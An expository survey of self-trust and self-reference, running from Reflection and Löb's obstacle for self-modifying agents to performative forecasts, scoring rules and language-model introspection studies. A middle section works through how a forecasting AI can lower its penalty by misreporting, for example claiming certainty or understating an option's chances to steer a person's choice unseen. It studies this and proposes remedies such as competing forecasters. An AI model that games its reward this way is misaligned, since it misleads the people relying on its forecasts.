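If Ann's credence in rain were 0.3, she would expect tonight's news to raise it, and she might as well raise it now. Philosophers call this principle Reflection. *Reflection, Introspection, and Book* (Zollman and Dorst, 2024) uses the same numbers and states the principle as a rule about averages: today's credence should equal the credence one expects to have later. In Bas van Fraassen's 1984 version, Ann should now be 60 percent confident of rain on the supposition that her credence tonight will be 0.6. The rule about averages follows from this version.

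Reflection requires less than self-trust. Ann only has to think that she can't predict whether her later opinion will on balance be higher or lower than her present one, not that it will be true.

Even so, the Reflection principle sometimes gives terrible advice. Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, sorts the counterexamples into six types. Someone about to take a drug that makes people 99 percent sure they can fly by flapping their arms shouldn't become 99 percent sure of it now. Someone eating spaghetti may know that she will forget the meal and later put the chance that she had spaghetti at 10 percent, because that is how often she has it. She should ignore this while the plate is in front of her. In Frank Arntzenius's example, the traveller doesn't even lose any memories. Monks toss a coin to decide whether she goes to Shangri-La by the mountains or by the sea, and if she goes by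 sea they will replace her memories of the journey with memories of the mountains. She goes by the mountains, so they leave her memory alone. But once she arrives, she can't rule out that she came by sea and had her memories replaced, so her credence that she came by the mountains drops from 1 to 1/2.

Briggs repairs Reflection by restricting it to reasoners who are certain that they will learn nothing false and will conditionalize on what they learn. To conditionalize on a claim is to adopt the credences you already had on the supposition that it was true. Someone who is nearly certain of meeting both conditions should come close to obeying Reflection. Briggs derives the qualified principle from the laws of probability and a few idealizing assumptions, including that the reasoner knows her own credences perfectly.

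Zollman and Dorst show why that assumption matters. Suppose that if a fair coin lands heads, Ann will learn that it did, and if it lands tails, her credence in heads will stay at 0.5. Her credence in heads is 0.5 now, but her expected later credence is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. After tails, she could infer from her own uncertainty that the coin didn't land heads, but only if she knows she is unsure. If she doesn't, a bookmaker can take 50 cents from her whichever way the coin lands. Today he buys a ticket from her for 50 cents that pays a dollar if the coin lands heads. Tomorrow he asks what she would charge for another. If she says a dollar, the coin landed heads, and he collects a dollar on his ticket. If she says 50 cents, it landed tails, and he sells her two worthless tickets for 50 cents each.

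But Ann also hears the price she quotes. If she knows that she reliably acts on her credences, she can infer from quoting 50 cents that she is unsure, and therefore that the coin landed tails. Reflection then holds again. Zollman and Dorst conclude that ignorance of one's credences causes lasting failures of Reflection only if the link between credence and action is also unreliable.

### An agent that acts only on proofs

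Relying on later conclusions is harder for a system that needs proof before it acts. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) studied agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, so that the design repeats like tiles on a floor. Löb's theorem is an obstacle to the simplest way of building such an agent.

Suppose a program controls a dam and takes an action, such as moving a gate, only when it has proved that the valley will stay dry. It could hand control to a faster program that follows the same rule and uses the same formal system. Handing over control is also an action, so the original program needs a proof that the valley will stay dry afterwards.

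1. The program knows that its successor will move a gate only after proving that the move is safe.
2. It can't go through the successor's moves one by one. If it could work them all out in advance, it wouldn't need a faster successor.
3. So it needs a general principle: if the formal system proves that a move is safe, the move is safe.
4. By Löb's theorem, the system provides this principle only for moves that it can already prove safe.

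The program can approve a successor whose formal system is weaker than its own. Let T₀ be Peano arithmetic together with some facts about the dam. T₁ adds to T₀, for every sentence p, "if T₀ proves p, then p". T₂ extends T₁ in the same way, with "if T₁ proves p, then p" for every sentence p.

| Generation | Acts on proofs in | Can approve a successor that uses |
|---|---|---|
| First | T₂ | T₁ |
| Second | T₁ | T₀ |
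| Third | T₀ | Only something weaker than T₀ |

The third program can't approve an exact copy of itself, even though its reasoning may be faultless and the copy safe. Starting with T₁₀₀ only delays this problem until the hundred-and-first generation. Each generation can prove less than the one before, which is the reverse of what self-improvement should achieve. The problem also extends beyond dams and successors. Ahrenbach points out that most formal models of agents in game theory, computer science and philosophy rest on logics that run into Löb's theorem.

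People trust arithmetic without proving it sound. A forum post, *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*, proposes that an artificial agent could do the same with its own logic. The agent would hold this belief outside the logic, as a belief about how the symbols relate to the world, and would test it against experience. It would then accept another agent's proof for the same reason it accepts its own.

A commenter objects that the logic and the outside belief together form a new system, which trusts the old logic but not itself. The post's author replies that the first agent only has to trust its successor's proofs in the old logic, so the successor needn't hold the outside belief. That seems right for two generations. With a third, the successor has to approve an agent of its own, partly on the basis of its outside belief. The first agent must then trust a decision that rests on that belief as well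 as on proofs, so the commenter's objection applies again.

### Four kinds of trust

In *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, Weaver (2013) finds the same difficulty in an agent with no successor. The agent reasons in a system S and is allowed to take some action once it has proved A. In each of the following situations it seems entitled to act, but it can't.

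| Kind of trust | What the agent has established |
|---|---|
| Naturalistic | Its assistant, which also reasons in S, has proved A. |
| Reflective | S proves A, but the proof is too long for anyone to write out. |
| Reflectively coherent | A has the form "every n is F", and for each n, S proves that n is F. |
| Disjunctive | Either A is true or S proves A. |

One could let the agent act on a proof that A is provable as well as on a proof of A. This handles the cases of the assistant and the very long proof. It doesn't help with "either A is true or S proves A", because the agent may be unable to find out which. It also doesn't help with reflectively coherent trust, because knowing that each case is provable isn't the same as knowing that the general claim is provable.

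Weaver shows that no consistent system S can always make that last step, from "S proves each case" to "every case holds", if S includes Peano arithmetic and a computer could list its axioms. Let "n is F" mean that n is not the code of a proof of 0 = 1 in S. S can prove that it proves "n is F" for every n. If n isn't the code of such a proof, a finite check confirms it, so S proves that n is F. If n is the code of such a proof, S is inconsistent and proves everything, including that n is F. If S could then conclude that every n is F, it would prove its own consistency, which is impossible by Gödel's second theorem.

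Weaver's own repair adds a predicate, "assertible", which applies to a sentence when there is a perfect rational justification for asserting it. The extended system accepts that if A, then A is assertible. It doesn't accept the converse, and it doesn't assume that every sentence is either assertible or not. It can prove that all its own theorems are assertible. Weaver then adds a rule that whatever the agent may do on the basis of A, it may also do on the basis of "A is assertible".

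The agent can now use its assistant's work, because if S proves A, then A is assertible. If the agent knows that either A is true or S proves A, then A is assertible in both cases. If, for each n, S proves that n is F, then each of these claims is assertible, and the claim that every n is F is also assertible by one of Weaver's axioms.

The sentence "This sentence is not assertible" does not lead the system to a contradiction. If the sentence were true, it would not be assertible, but by the first principle it would be assertible, so it is false. The system can also conclude that the sentence's negation is assertible. To reach a contradiction, the system would need a rule that lets it move from "this is assertible" to "this is true", and it has no such rule.

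Weaver proves that if the axioms of S are true, the extended system never proves a false sentence of arithmetic or proves that a false sentence is assertible. But suppose S is Peano arithmetic plus the false axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. No contradiction follows, but the extended system proves that every sentence is assertible, including 0 = 1. An agent that followed Weaver's rule could then justify anything. The agent can't make sure that its axioms are true, so somebody else has to do this before switching it on.

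Successors that act by themselves still pose a difficulty. Weaver's simplest suggestion is to let the second agent prove theorems but not act on them, which makes it an assistant. If the second agent does act, the first has to prove that the goal is assertible to some degree κ₁ (assertible that it is assertible, and so on, κ₁ times), the second must prove it to degree κ₁ − 1, the next to degree κ₁ − 2, and so on without end. The whole description is consistent because every finite part of it is, but κ₁ can't be an ordinary whole number, since that would eventually run out. Weaver suggests thinking of it as an unspecified, very large number. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also found two ways to build endless chains of agents without loss of strength. Weaver thinks these are similarly artificial and that this is probably unavoidable.

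### Testing a successor

Instead of relying on proofs, developers could use an automatic test to decide whether each new version is better than the last. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, find much the same limit as Zhang and colleagues. No test that always finishes can accept every real improvement and reject everything else. A candidate to replace a bad program can run the test on itself and be good exactly when the test rejects it, so the test judges it wrongly. The limit still holds if the test can use randomness and err up to a third of the time.

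The theorem allows a test that never accepts a bad update. A test that rejects every update meets this condition, and a cautious test could still accept the many good updates that it can check. Moser and colleagues also show that both guarantees hold again if there are finitely many candidates and each runs for a limited time, since the test can then try them all. But the guarantees apply only to the score in those limited trials, and they construct a chain of updates in which that score rises at every step while the true score falls.

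### Trusting later credences

Löb's theorem is about proof, and *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) starts from Stuart Armstrong's observation that the theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. The paper sketches some positive results. It defines an agent as trusting its later self if, given the chance, the agent wouldn't prefer to modify that later self. The paper's agents use updateless decision theory, which means they choose what they would have wanted to commit to before they knew which situation they were in.

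If such an agent chooses its whole plan at once, and its success depends only on its outward behavior, it never gains by modifying itself. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because an agent that settles everything at the start doesn't rely on later reasoning. A realistic agent makes decisions as they come up, and its expectations about its own choices can then lead it to a worse outcome. Suppose it chooses between a red and a green button, loses its memory of the choice, and chooses again. It gets $10 for green twice, $5 for red twice and nothing for a mixture. If it expects its other choice to be red, it will press red, so it would do better to rewire itself to press green both times.

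Their next theorem assumes that there are no such traps. They admit that the agent's trust then depends on a "bold and unjustifiable assumption", and they look for weaker assumptions. Using probabilities removes the logical barrier, but the agent still needs some reason to expect its later decisions to be good.

Logical induction, which treats credences as market prices, gives a system a reason of sorts to rely on its later conclusions. If a logical inductor's later credences were predictably too high or too low, a trader could profit, so in the long run its current credence comes close to the credence it expects to have on a given later day. It therefore satisfies Reflection up to an error that shrinks towards zero.

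The self-trust theorem goes further. Let φₙ be the sentence under consideration on day n, and choose a probability p and a small margin δ. Let I be 0 if the inductor's credence in φₙ on the later day is p or less, and 1 if it is more than p + δ, with a straight line in between. Write Eₙ for what the inductor expects on day n, and count φₙ as 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. Then, as n grows,

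Eₙ(φₙ × I) ≥ p × Eₙ(I),

again with an error that shrinks towards zero. With p at 0.7, this means roughly that if the inductor now supposes that it will later be clearly more than 70 percent confident of a sentence, it is at least about 70 percent confident on that supposition. The formula promises little when the inductor thinks such a later credence very unlikely.

That exception is needed because paradoxical sentences would make the theorem false without the margin δ. One such sentence is "On the later day, the price of this sentence will be below 80 cents." If the inductor supposes that the price will be 80 cents or more, its credence in the sentence falls to about zero, because the sentence would then be false. Its later self would be at least 80 percent confident in the sentence, and the inductor expects that later self to be wrong. This does not conflict with the theorem, because the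 inductor has learned that the price will be extremely close to 80 cents. It gives almost no weight to a price that is *clearly* higher, so both sides of the formula are close to zero.

Van Fraassen's principle about supposition therefore fails here for a purely logical reason. The inductor makes the exception because it understands the sentence, not because of a drug or forgetting. The rule about averages still holds, since the inductor's credence is about 80 percent today and it expects a credence of about 80 percent later.

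Paul Christiano and co-authors have suggested that heuristic estimators might also avoid the obstacle to trusting successors. A heuristic estimator is a hypothetical algorithm that estimates a mathematical quantity from arguments short of proof and can revise its estimate given further arguments. It never has to assert that all its conclusions are true. Being unable to predict its own errors might be enough, which is close to what Reflection requires of Ann.

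### Forecasting one's own conclusions

A system can predict what it will conclude later without being able to vouch for that conclusion. Ann can predict that the drug will convince her that she can fly. The dam's controller may be able to predict that its successor will open a gate tomorrow without being able to prove that this is safe. Löb's theorem limits what a system can vouch for, but how well it forecasts depends mostly on skill, except where its behaviour depends on the forecast itself.

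Reflective oracles handle that exception by answering at random in exactly the cases where a definite answer would make itself false. Wyeth and colleagues apply them to Self-AIXI, an idealised agent that Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023. A chess program normally chooses a move by searching through sequences of possible later moves, which soon takes a lot of computation. Self-AIXI avoids this search by learning from its past behaviour what it tends to do, predicting its later actions from that, and choosing the current action with the best expected result given those predictions. Wyeth and colleagues think human planning is arguably similar, since people make plans without knowing which strategy they will end up following.

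Catt and colleagues argued that such an agent would come to act optimally, but they assumed that its actual strategy was among those it considered when predicting itself. This is hard to arrange because the agent's choices depend on its predictions, which tends to make it more complicated than anything it can predict. Wyeth and colleagues prove that the assumption holds for the class of strategies that can consult a reflective oracle. The agent's own strategy belongs to that class, and the agent gives every strategy in the class some probability from the start. They prove this first for a limited range of environments and then for environments that can consult the same oracle.

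Sharing an oracle is easier to justify here than in a game, where it's hard to see why separate players would all have the same one. But the argument that Self-AIXI becomes optimal needs a further technical condition, and Wyeth and colleagues note that nobody has shown that this condition holds for any combination of strategies and environments.

Whether an actual language model can foresee where its reasoning will lead is a question for experiment. Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, used moral dilemmas with two options, A and B. They generated 750, kept only those on which three judge models differed enough, and put 196 in their benchmark. For each dilemma they compared three things:

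- **The reasoned choice.** The model writes out its reasoning and then chooses, ten times.
- **The prediction.** The model predicts which option it would eventually choose, without writing out any reasoning, also ten times.
- **The gut answer.** The model chooses immediately, and nobody asks it to predict anything.

The gut answer serves as a baseline because, if reasoning never changed a model's answer, the model could predict its conclusion by answering the dilemma without reasoning. Naphade and colleagues therefore measured how far both the predictions and the gut answers were from the reasoned choices. They used Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities match. For example, if a model chooses A in 90 percent of its reasoned runs, a prediction of 80 percent has a divergence of about 0.04, and a gut answer split evenly between A and B has a divergence of about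 0.37.

GPT-5.2's predictions were on average much closer to its reasoned choices than its gut answers were. Scores on the benchmark's prediction task ranged from 54 percent for Hermes 4 405B to 70 percent for Llama 3.3 70B. Grok 4.1 Fast had the best average across the four tasks but scored only 59 percent on this one. Models also predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021), but that comparison covers all the tasks, including guessing a word in one's own next reply, so it is weak evidence about dilemmas in particular.

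Naphade and colleagues overstate the GPT-5.2 result when they take it to show definitively that models have hidden access to their long-term behaviour. Their own study of a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, suggests that asking for a prediction may simply make the model think harder about the dilemma. When they asked it for a prediction, its attention in one late layer spread over more of the dilemma than when it gave a gut answer. Transferring the wider pattern to the gut answer reproduced 23.9 percent of the difference between the two answers. They conjecture that the wider attention leads to a more careful analysis, like the one that written reasoning would provide. If so, the model's prediction would be closer to its reasoned answer even if it represented nothing about its later reasoning. One could test this by asking for a careful immediate answer, without mentioning prediction, and seeing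 whether it comes equally close to the reasoned one.

The gap between GPT-5.2's predictions and its gut answers is not necessarily a failure of Reflection, although it also looks like one when the model expects its reasoning to favour A but its immediate answer leans towards B. The model's choices may not express credences at all, and Reflection applies only if the model has grounds to think that reasoning improves its answers. These dilemmas can't supply such grounds because they have no agreed solutions. The experiment measures forecasting skill, and Löb's theorem would not explain a model's poor performance on it.

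## Can a report be honest if making it changes the answer?

Even a system that forecasts its own replies perfectly can't correctly answer "Will you answer no to this question?" with a yes or a no. If it answers "yes", it claims that it will answer "no", and it hasn't. If it answers "no", it claims that it won't answer "no", and it just has. A bystander who knows which word is coming can correctly say whether the system will answer "no". The system can hold the same correct belief, unlike Ann with "I do not believe this sentence", but it can't give that belief as its answer.

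A system that knows less about itself can answer honestly by Friedl and colleagues' definition. Suppose it picks "yes" or "no" by tossing a coin and hasn't yet seen how the coin landed. Both answers seem equally probable to it, so either one counts as honest. But it can work out that whichever answer it gives will be false. A definition that suits such cases has to depend on what the system believes after it answers.

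The question "Will you answer yes to this question?" causes less trouble, because whichever answer you give makes itself true. Smullyan imagined offering you a million dollars to answer one yes-or-no question truthfully, then asking whether you will either answer "no" or pay him two million dollars. If you answer "no", the first alternative is true, so your answer is false. If you answer "yes", your answer is true only if you pay him. A system that had to answer every question truthfully would be open to the same trick.

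### Telling someone what they will do

In 1960 the neuroscientist Donald MacKay made a related argument about free choice. Suppose that Ann's brain obeys deterministic laws, and that a scientist with a complete description of it predicts that she will order tea. The prediction is reliable as long as he doesn't tell her. If he tells her and she believes him, her brain changes, so his description is out of date and she may order coffee. MacKay held that the prediction can't become true for Ann before she chooses, even though onlookers can test it and find it correct. Fink explains in *Indeterminacy of a Free Choice* that MacKay didn't regard Ann as merely ignorant of a truth that the scientist knows.

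Karl Popper argued in 1950 that no machine can fully predict its own future states, since each prediction alters the machine and so requires another. Fink replies to both that a powerful enough predictor could allow for the effects of its own announcement. In classical physics, an instrument may disturb what it measures, but physicists can calculate the disturbance. The scientist could likewise look for a prediction that comes true once Ann has heard it. Fink admits that this intuition is fallible.

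Whether the scientist can announce a correct prediction depends on how Ann responds to it. If she orders tea whatever anyone tells her, he can correctly announce that she will order tea. If she always orders the drink he didn't predict, no prediction he announces to her can be correct, however powerful his computer. So MacKay is right about some choices, but hearing a prediction doesn't always make it false.

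### Forecasts that change events

Economists have the same problem on a larger scale. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts were impossible because people would act on them. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives more recent examples. If a website predicts that a visitor will like a video and displays it prominently, she is more likely to watch it. If a traffic service predicts that a road will be quiet, drivers switch to it and fill it up.

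Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani answered Morgenstern in 1954, as did Herbert Simon. Suppose that publishing a forecast p gives the event the probability f(p). The forecast is correct after publication if f(p) = p, which happens where the graph of f meets the diagonal. If f is continuous, its graph runs from the left edge of a square to the right edge without a break, so it must touch the diagonal somewhere, and a correct public forecast exists.

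Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, turn this into a standard of honesty. A report is honest if it matches what the forecaster believes after making it, so an honest report is a fixed point of f. They assume that the forecaster knows f and that the person asking doesn't. There may be no honest report, one or several:

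- **None.** The event happens if the published forecast is below 50 percent, and otherwise doesn't. This requires a jump in f.
- **One.** If f is continuous and any change in the forecast changes the probability by a smaller amount, in a fixed proportion at most, there is exactly one fixed point.
- **Several.** A newspaper forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and its readers decide whether to withdraw their money. In Oesterheld and colleagues' version, f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9), so forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 percent are all honest.

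In the first case, a forecaster can still do well on average by choosing its forecasts at random. If it publishes 49.9 percent half the time and 50.1 percent the other half, the event happens half the time, which matches a forecast of about 50 percent. Perdomo (2025) proves a general result of this kind in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*. The method runs a learning algorithm for n rounds, then picks at random one of the n forecasting rules it produces. With suitable algorithms, the average errors shrink in proportion to 1/√n, even if f jumps.

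But this gives the forecaster a good record without making its individual reports honest. After publishing 49.9 percent, it knows the event is certain to happen. The tests in Perdomo's worked examples vary smoothly with the forecast, so they barely distinguish 49.9 from 50.1 percent.

Perdomo also proves that forecasts can pass every test of this sort and still explain none of the variation in outcomes. This happens, for example, if the event's probability always equals the published forecast. A forecast of 50 percent is then honest but gives people as little information as possible, while a forecast of 100 percent is equally honest and never wrong. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish learning about the world from steering it, both of which can make forecasts more accurate.

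### Why a reward for accuracy can favour dishonesty

Developers might try to encourage honest forecasts with a proper scoring rule, such as squared error, under which reporting one's real credence gives the best expected score. But the guarantee assumes that the report doesn't affect the event.

Suppose that after a report p the event has probability 0.3 + 0.5p. The honest report is 0.6, because 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6. Its expected squared error is

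0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24.

If the system reports 1 instead, the probability rises to 0.8 and the expected error is only

0.8 × 0² + 0.2 × 1² = 0.2.

The system scores better by claiming to be certain, though it knows the event has a 20 percent chance of not happening. This is because its expected error is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), where p is the reported probability and q is the actual probability. The first term measures how far the report is from the truth, and the second measures how unpredictable the event is.

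| Report | Actual probability | Error from misreporting | Error from unpredictability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

In this example the total penalty is always 0.3 − 0.1p, so any exaggeration lowers it. Even raising the report from 0.6 to 0.61 helps, because it adds only 0.000025 to the penalty for inaccuracy and removes about 0.001 by making the event more predictable.

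Other proper scoring rules have the same weakness. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strict rule (one under which only the real credence gets the best score) and every report that leaves each outcome possible, there is a response f for which that report is the only honest one but another report scores better. For a smooth f picked at random, under mild conditions, the best-scoring report has zero probability of being honest unless it rules out some outcome.

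They also bound how far the best-scoring report can be from the actual probability. For squared error and a yes-or-no event, the gap is at most the steepness of f times the report's distance from 0.5. In the example, this bound is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the actual gap is 0.2. So a forecaster with little influence can't gain much by lying. But in simulations with simple response functions, errors of more than 5 to 10 percentage points were common.

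For yes-or-no events, a scoring rule can make the gap arbitrarily small if its stakes grow exponentially with the reported probability. Oesterheld and colleagues note that this might mean paying a human forecaster millions of dollars for accuracy near 2/3 and a few cents near 1/2. They prove that every rule that guarantees a very small gap has this defect. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can guarantee an arbitrarily small gap unless the forecaster has no influence.

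A reward for accuracy also favours some honest reports over others. In the bank example, the expected squared error is 0.24 for a forecast of 60 percent and 0.09 for a forecast of 10 or 90 percent. A forecaster that aims only for accuracy therefore has no reason to prefer the forecast that probably saves the bank to the one that probably ruins it.

### Rewarding something else

Oesterheld and colleagues' alternatives treat the event's probability as fixed while the system adjusts its report. Suppose the system in the earlier example starts by reporting 1. The event then has probability 0.8, so the system next reports 0.8. That makes the probability 0.7, so it reports 0.7, then 0.65, then 0.625, with each report closer to 0.6. Gradual training can work similarly if it moves the model's reports towards the observed outcomes without rewarding the model for changing them. A prediction market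 also ends up close to an honest forecast if each trader is too small to affect the event much.

These methods don't give the system a preference among honest reports, but they don't select a good one either. In the bank example, repeated adjustment leads to 10 percent if it starts just below 60 percent and to 90 percent if it starts just above, so the bank's fate depends on the starting point.

In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) suggests paying forecasters a fixed fee and penalising them if an audit finds that they misreported. The fee must be fixed because, if an audit is added to a proper scoring rule instead, forecasters can still gain from misreporting in nearly every case. Chan acknowledges that the auditor needs some knowledge of the true probability, and that it is unclear how to penalise an algorithm.

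Chan's standard of honesty also differs from the fixed-point one. In one model, a confident election forecast keeps the leading candidate's supporters at home. Suppose the candidate has a 90 percent chance of winning before any forecast is published. Chan's audit rewards a report of 90 percent, but publishing that report lowers the candidate's chance to about 64 percent. The fixed point is about 78 percent, the forecast that remains correct after publication.

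*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) later proposed making forecasters compete. It considers a person who asks what would happen under each available action and then chooses one. The forecast then can't affect what follows from a given action, but it can still affect which action the person chooses. Suppose action A has a 50 percent chance of a good result and action B has a 25 percent chance. An honest forecast has an expected squared error of 0.25 for A and 0.1875 for B, so a forecaster can lower its expected error by saying that A has only a 20 percent chance. The person then chooses B, and nobody finds out that the forecast for A was false.

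Hudson proposes asking two forecasters and scoring each by its own accuracy minus the other's. A forecaster then gains nothing by steering the person towards a predictable action, because that helps both forecasters equally. The person believes the more favourable forecast for each action. If one forecaster understates A's chances, the other can tell the truth about A, get A chosen and score better. Hudson proves that in equilibrium, when neither forecaster can gain by changing its report alone, the person chooses the best action and both forecasters report honestly about it. Among scoring rules that don't favour particular outcomes in advance, only this kind of competition works.

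The subtraction also helps in the earlier example if the event's probability depends on the average of two reports. Suppose one forecaster reports 0.6 and the other 1. The average is 0.8, so the event has probability 0.7. The first forecaster has an expected error of 0.22 and the second 0.30, so the one who exaggerates does worse.

Hudson's theorem assumes that both forecasters know the true probabilities and reach an equilibrium. Under the basic rule, they gain nothing by being honest about actions that the person doesn't take. The actions also need detailed descriptions, because if someone asks only which restaurant to choose, a forecast can still influence what they order there. In a simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, competition kept models from learning to manipulate the choice and reduced manipulation they had already learned. This result is encouraging, but it is far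 from evidence about large language models, which are difficult to train to report honestly even when the report changes nothing.

### Disclosing everything

A developer might instead require a system to disclose every truth about itself, including truths about its own disclosures. Alpay and Alakkad (2025), in *Fixed-Point Theorems and the Ethics of Radical Transparency*, argue that this is logically impossible. A simple example supports their conclusion. The sentence "The system never discloses this sentence" works like "Nobody knows this sentence." Disclosing it would make it false, so a system that discloses only truths has to leave it out. The sentence is then true, and anyone else can publish it.

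Alpay and Alakkad's main theorem is stronger, but it is false as stated. They claim that no disclosure predicate can both apply only to true sentences and be total, meaning that every sentence is either disclosed or not. A predicate that applies to no sentence meets both conditions. Their proof also needs the assumption that the system discloses whatever it can prove. Adding that assumption gives Montague's theorem with "disclosed" in place of "known".

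They also use a theorem of the mathematician William Lawvere to argue that disclosure and people's responses to it must have an equilibrium, which another round of disclosure and response wouldn't change. Their version would imply that every function from a set to itself leaves some member unchanged. But the function that swaps "yes" and "no" changes both, which is why "Will you answer no?" has no correct answer. Lawvere's theorem requires the set's members to encode every function from the set to itself, and no ordinary set with more than one member can do that.

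Another of their theorems concerns policies under which knowing more never leads to disclosing less. If risk never falls as disclosure grows, the smallest stable amount of disclosure is the least risky. This is correct, but it follows almost directly from the assumption about risk. They then claim that a single smallest solution still exists when the system must also meet a minimum standard of accountability. This fails if either of two files would satisfy the standard. Their proof stops after they concede that the smallest state might not meet the standard.

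Their argument that a harmful program can exploit any published audit is no stronger. It assumes that some harmful program "might pass the audit". If this means that one does pass, the conclusion repeats the assumption. Otherwise the audit might reject every program, and then none can exploit it. The existence of a harmful program that passes also doesn't depend on whether anyone publishes the audit.

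Their proposal for partial disclosure is more useful. It follows Kripke in leaving paradoxical sentences undetermined, and it covers every sentence whose truth the facts settle. A system can then be open about nearly everything a user would want to know, but it still needs a way to respond when a user asks about one of the undetermined sentences.

### Ways of answering

If a question has only one honest answer, the system can give it, even if doing so affects the event. If there are several, the system should tell the user. Forecasts of 10 and 90 percent for the bank are both honest, but choosing between them is a decision about the bank's future, and a system that reports only one makes that decision without telling anyone.

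Declining to answer avoids asserting anything false. If the system stays silent when someone asks "Will you answer no?", the correct answer is "no", but the system hasn't given it. Silence also defeats Smullyan's trick. But silence can affect events too. If a newspaper publishes a forecast for every bank except one, readers may rush to withdraw their money from that one. Declining also withholds information that the user may need.

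The system can keep most of that information by reporting conditionally: "If I report 60 percent, the probability will be 60 percent, and if I report 100 percent, it will be 80 percent." Such statements can be true whichever report the system would have made. They can be true even when no direct answer would be, as in "If I tell Ann that she will order tea, she will order coffee." But publishing the whole list is also a report, and readers may react to it differently from how they would react to any single number on it. They therefore can't learn from the list how likely the event is now that they have read it.

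The problem doesn't arise when a forecast can't affect the outcome. Grunberg and Modigliani called such forecasts private. For example, the scientist can write "tea" on paper and show it to Ann after she has ordered. Earlier proposals for AI forecasters, which Oesterheld and colleagues mention, have the system predict what would happen in a situation that its answer can't influence. The answer can be honest and accurate about that situation, but acting on it may create a different one. Forecasts like these suit research on how well a system predicts itself, but they are much less useful as public warnings, which are meant to change what people do.

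The best reply to "Will you answer no?" is to name the self-reference: "Neither yes nor no would be correct, because each would make itself false." The user can confirm that this is true by trying both answers. The system should try them first too, since the models in Bae's experiments often mistook solvable circular puzzles for contradictions. A model that made the same mistake about forecasts might refuse to give the honest and correct forecast of 60 percent in the earlier example.

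## How much access do language models have to their own states?

In Thomason's proof, Ann contradicts herself only because she notices what she believes. A language model that never notices its own beliefs avoids this contradiction, but it can only guess when a user asks whether it believes something. It can sometimes guess well by rereading what it has said. If the user asks about a sentence that hasn't come up before, the model has to consult its own state or rely on general information about language models.

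Both methods produce fluent answers in the first person. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro for a short poem about elephants and an account of how it wrote the poem. The account included reading the poem aloud several times, which Gemini can't have done. They conclude that Gemini was imitating the way people describe their writing.

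### The outsider test

Researchers usually try to distinguish imitation from access by comparing a model's predictions about itself with an outsider's. Ann knows that she is hungry without looking at herself, while a friend has to go by her face or what she says. If the friend has seen every meal Ann has eaten for years and Ann still predicts better when she will want lunch, she is using information that the friend lacks.

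To test whether a language model, A, has privileged access to its own states, researchers train A and a different model, B, on the same records of A's behavior. Both models then predict what A will do in new cases. If A's predictions are more accurate than B's, A has privileged access.

Felix Binder and co-authors ran such a test in 2024. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), they trained a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and it did so more accurately than a second model trained on the first one's behaviour. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) reports that Binder's team found no such advantage when the question was whether a hint in the prompt had changed the model's answer.

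Song and co-authors got a negative result in 2025 when they asked models whether sentences were grammatical and compared the replies with the probabilities the models assigned to those sentences. A model's replies matched its own probabilities no better than they matched other models'. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) points out that this result came from fairly small models.

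Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) applied the test to a model's internal workings in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. They trained several models to describe activations inside Llama-3.1-8B, including "features", which are directions in the activations that respond to one kind of input, such as the names of cities. The table gives two scores out of 100. The first measures how close the description of a feature is to a reference description, and the second measures how well a description of a whole activation predicts when similar activations occur.

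| Model that gives the description | Features | Whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B itself | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, its predecessor | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, its chatbot version | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, an unrelated model | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, a much larger relative | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, first taught to translate the activations | 74.1 | 33.8 |

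Llama-3.1-8B explained its own internal workings better than the unrelated model did, and better than a related model almost nine times its size. But its predecessor and its chatbot version did about as well, and neither has special access to what happens inside Llama-3.1-8B. They just encode information in nearly the same way. The larger model encodes it differently, and its score rose by ten points once it had learned to translate between the two encodings. Much of the advantage in this experiment therefore seems to come from similar encoding, so comparison with an unrelated model is too weak a test of special access.

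Similarity between models can also hide a model's access to its own states. If B is very similar to A, B can predict A's behavior by drawing on its own states. So if A and B predict A's behavior equally well, it may be that neither has access to its own states or that both do.

### Explaining a decision

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's explanations help other models predict its answers. For example, a model might judge that a patient has heart disease and explain why. Five other models then predict what it will say about a similar patient, first without the explanation and then with it. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, the explanations removed 11 to 37 percent of the predictors' errors.

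To test whether any sensible explanation would help as much, Mayne and colleagues replaced each one with an explanation from a model of a different family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations worked better in all five families, but the difference was small. It ranged from 1.7 percentage points for Gemma 3 to 4.3 for GPT-5, whose own explanations removed 35.9 percent of errors, compared with 31.7 percent for the substitutes.

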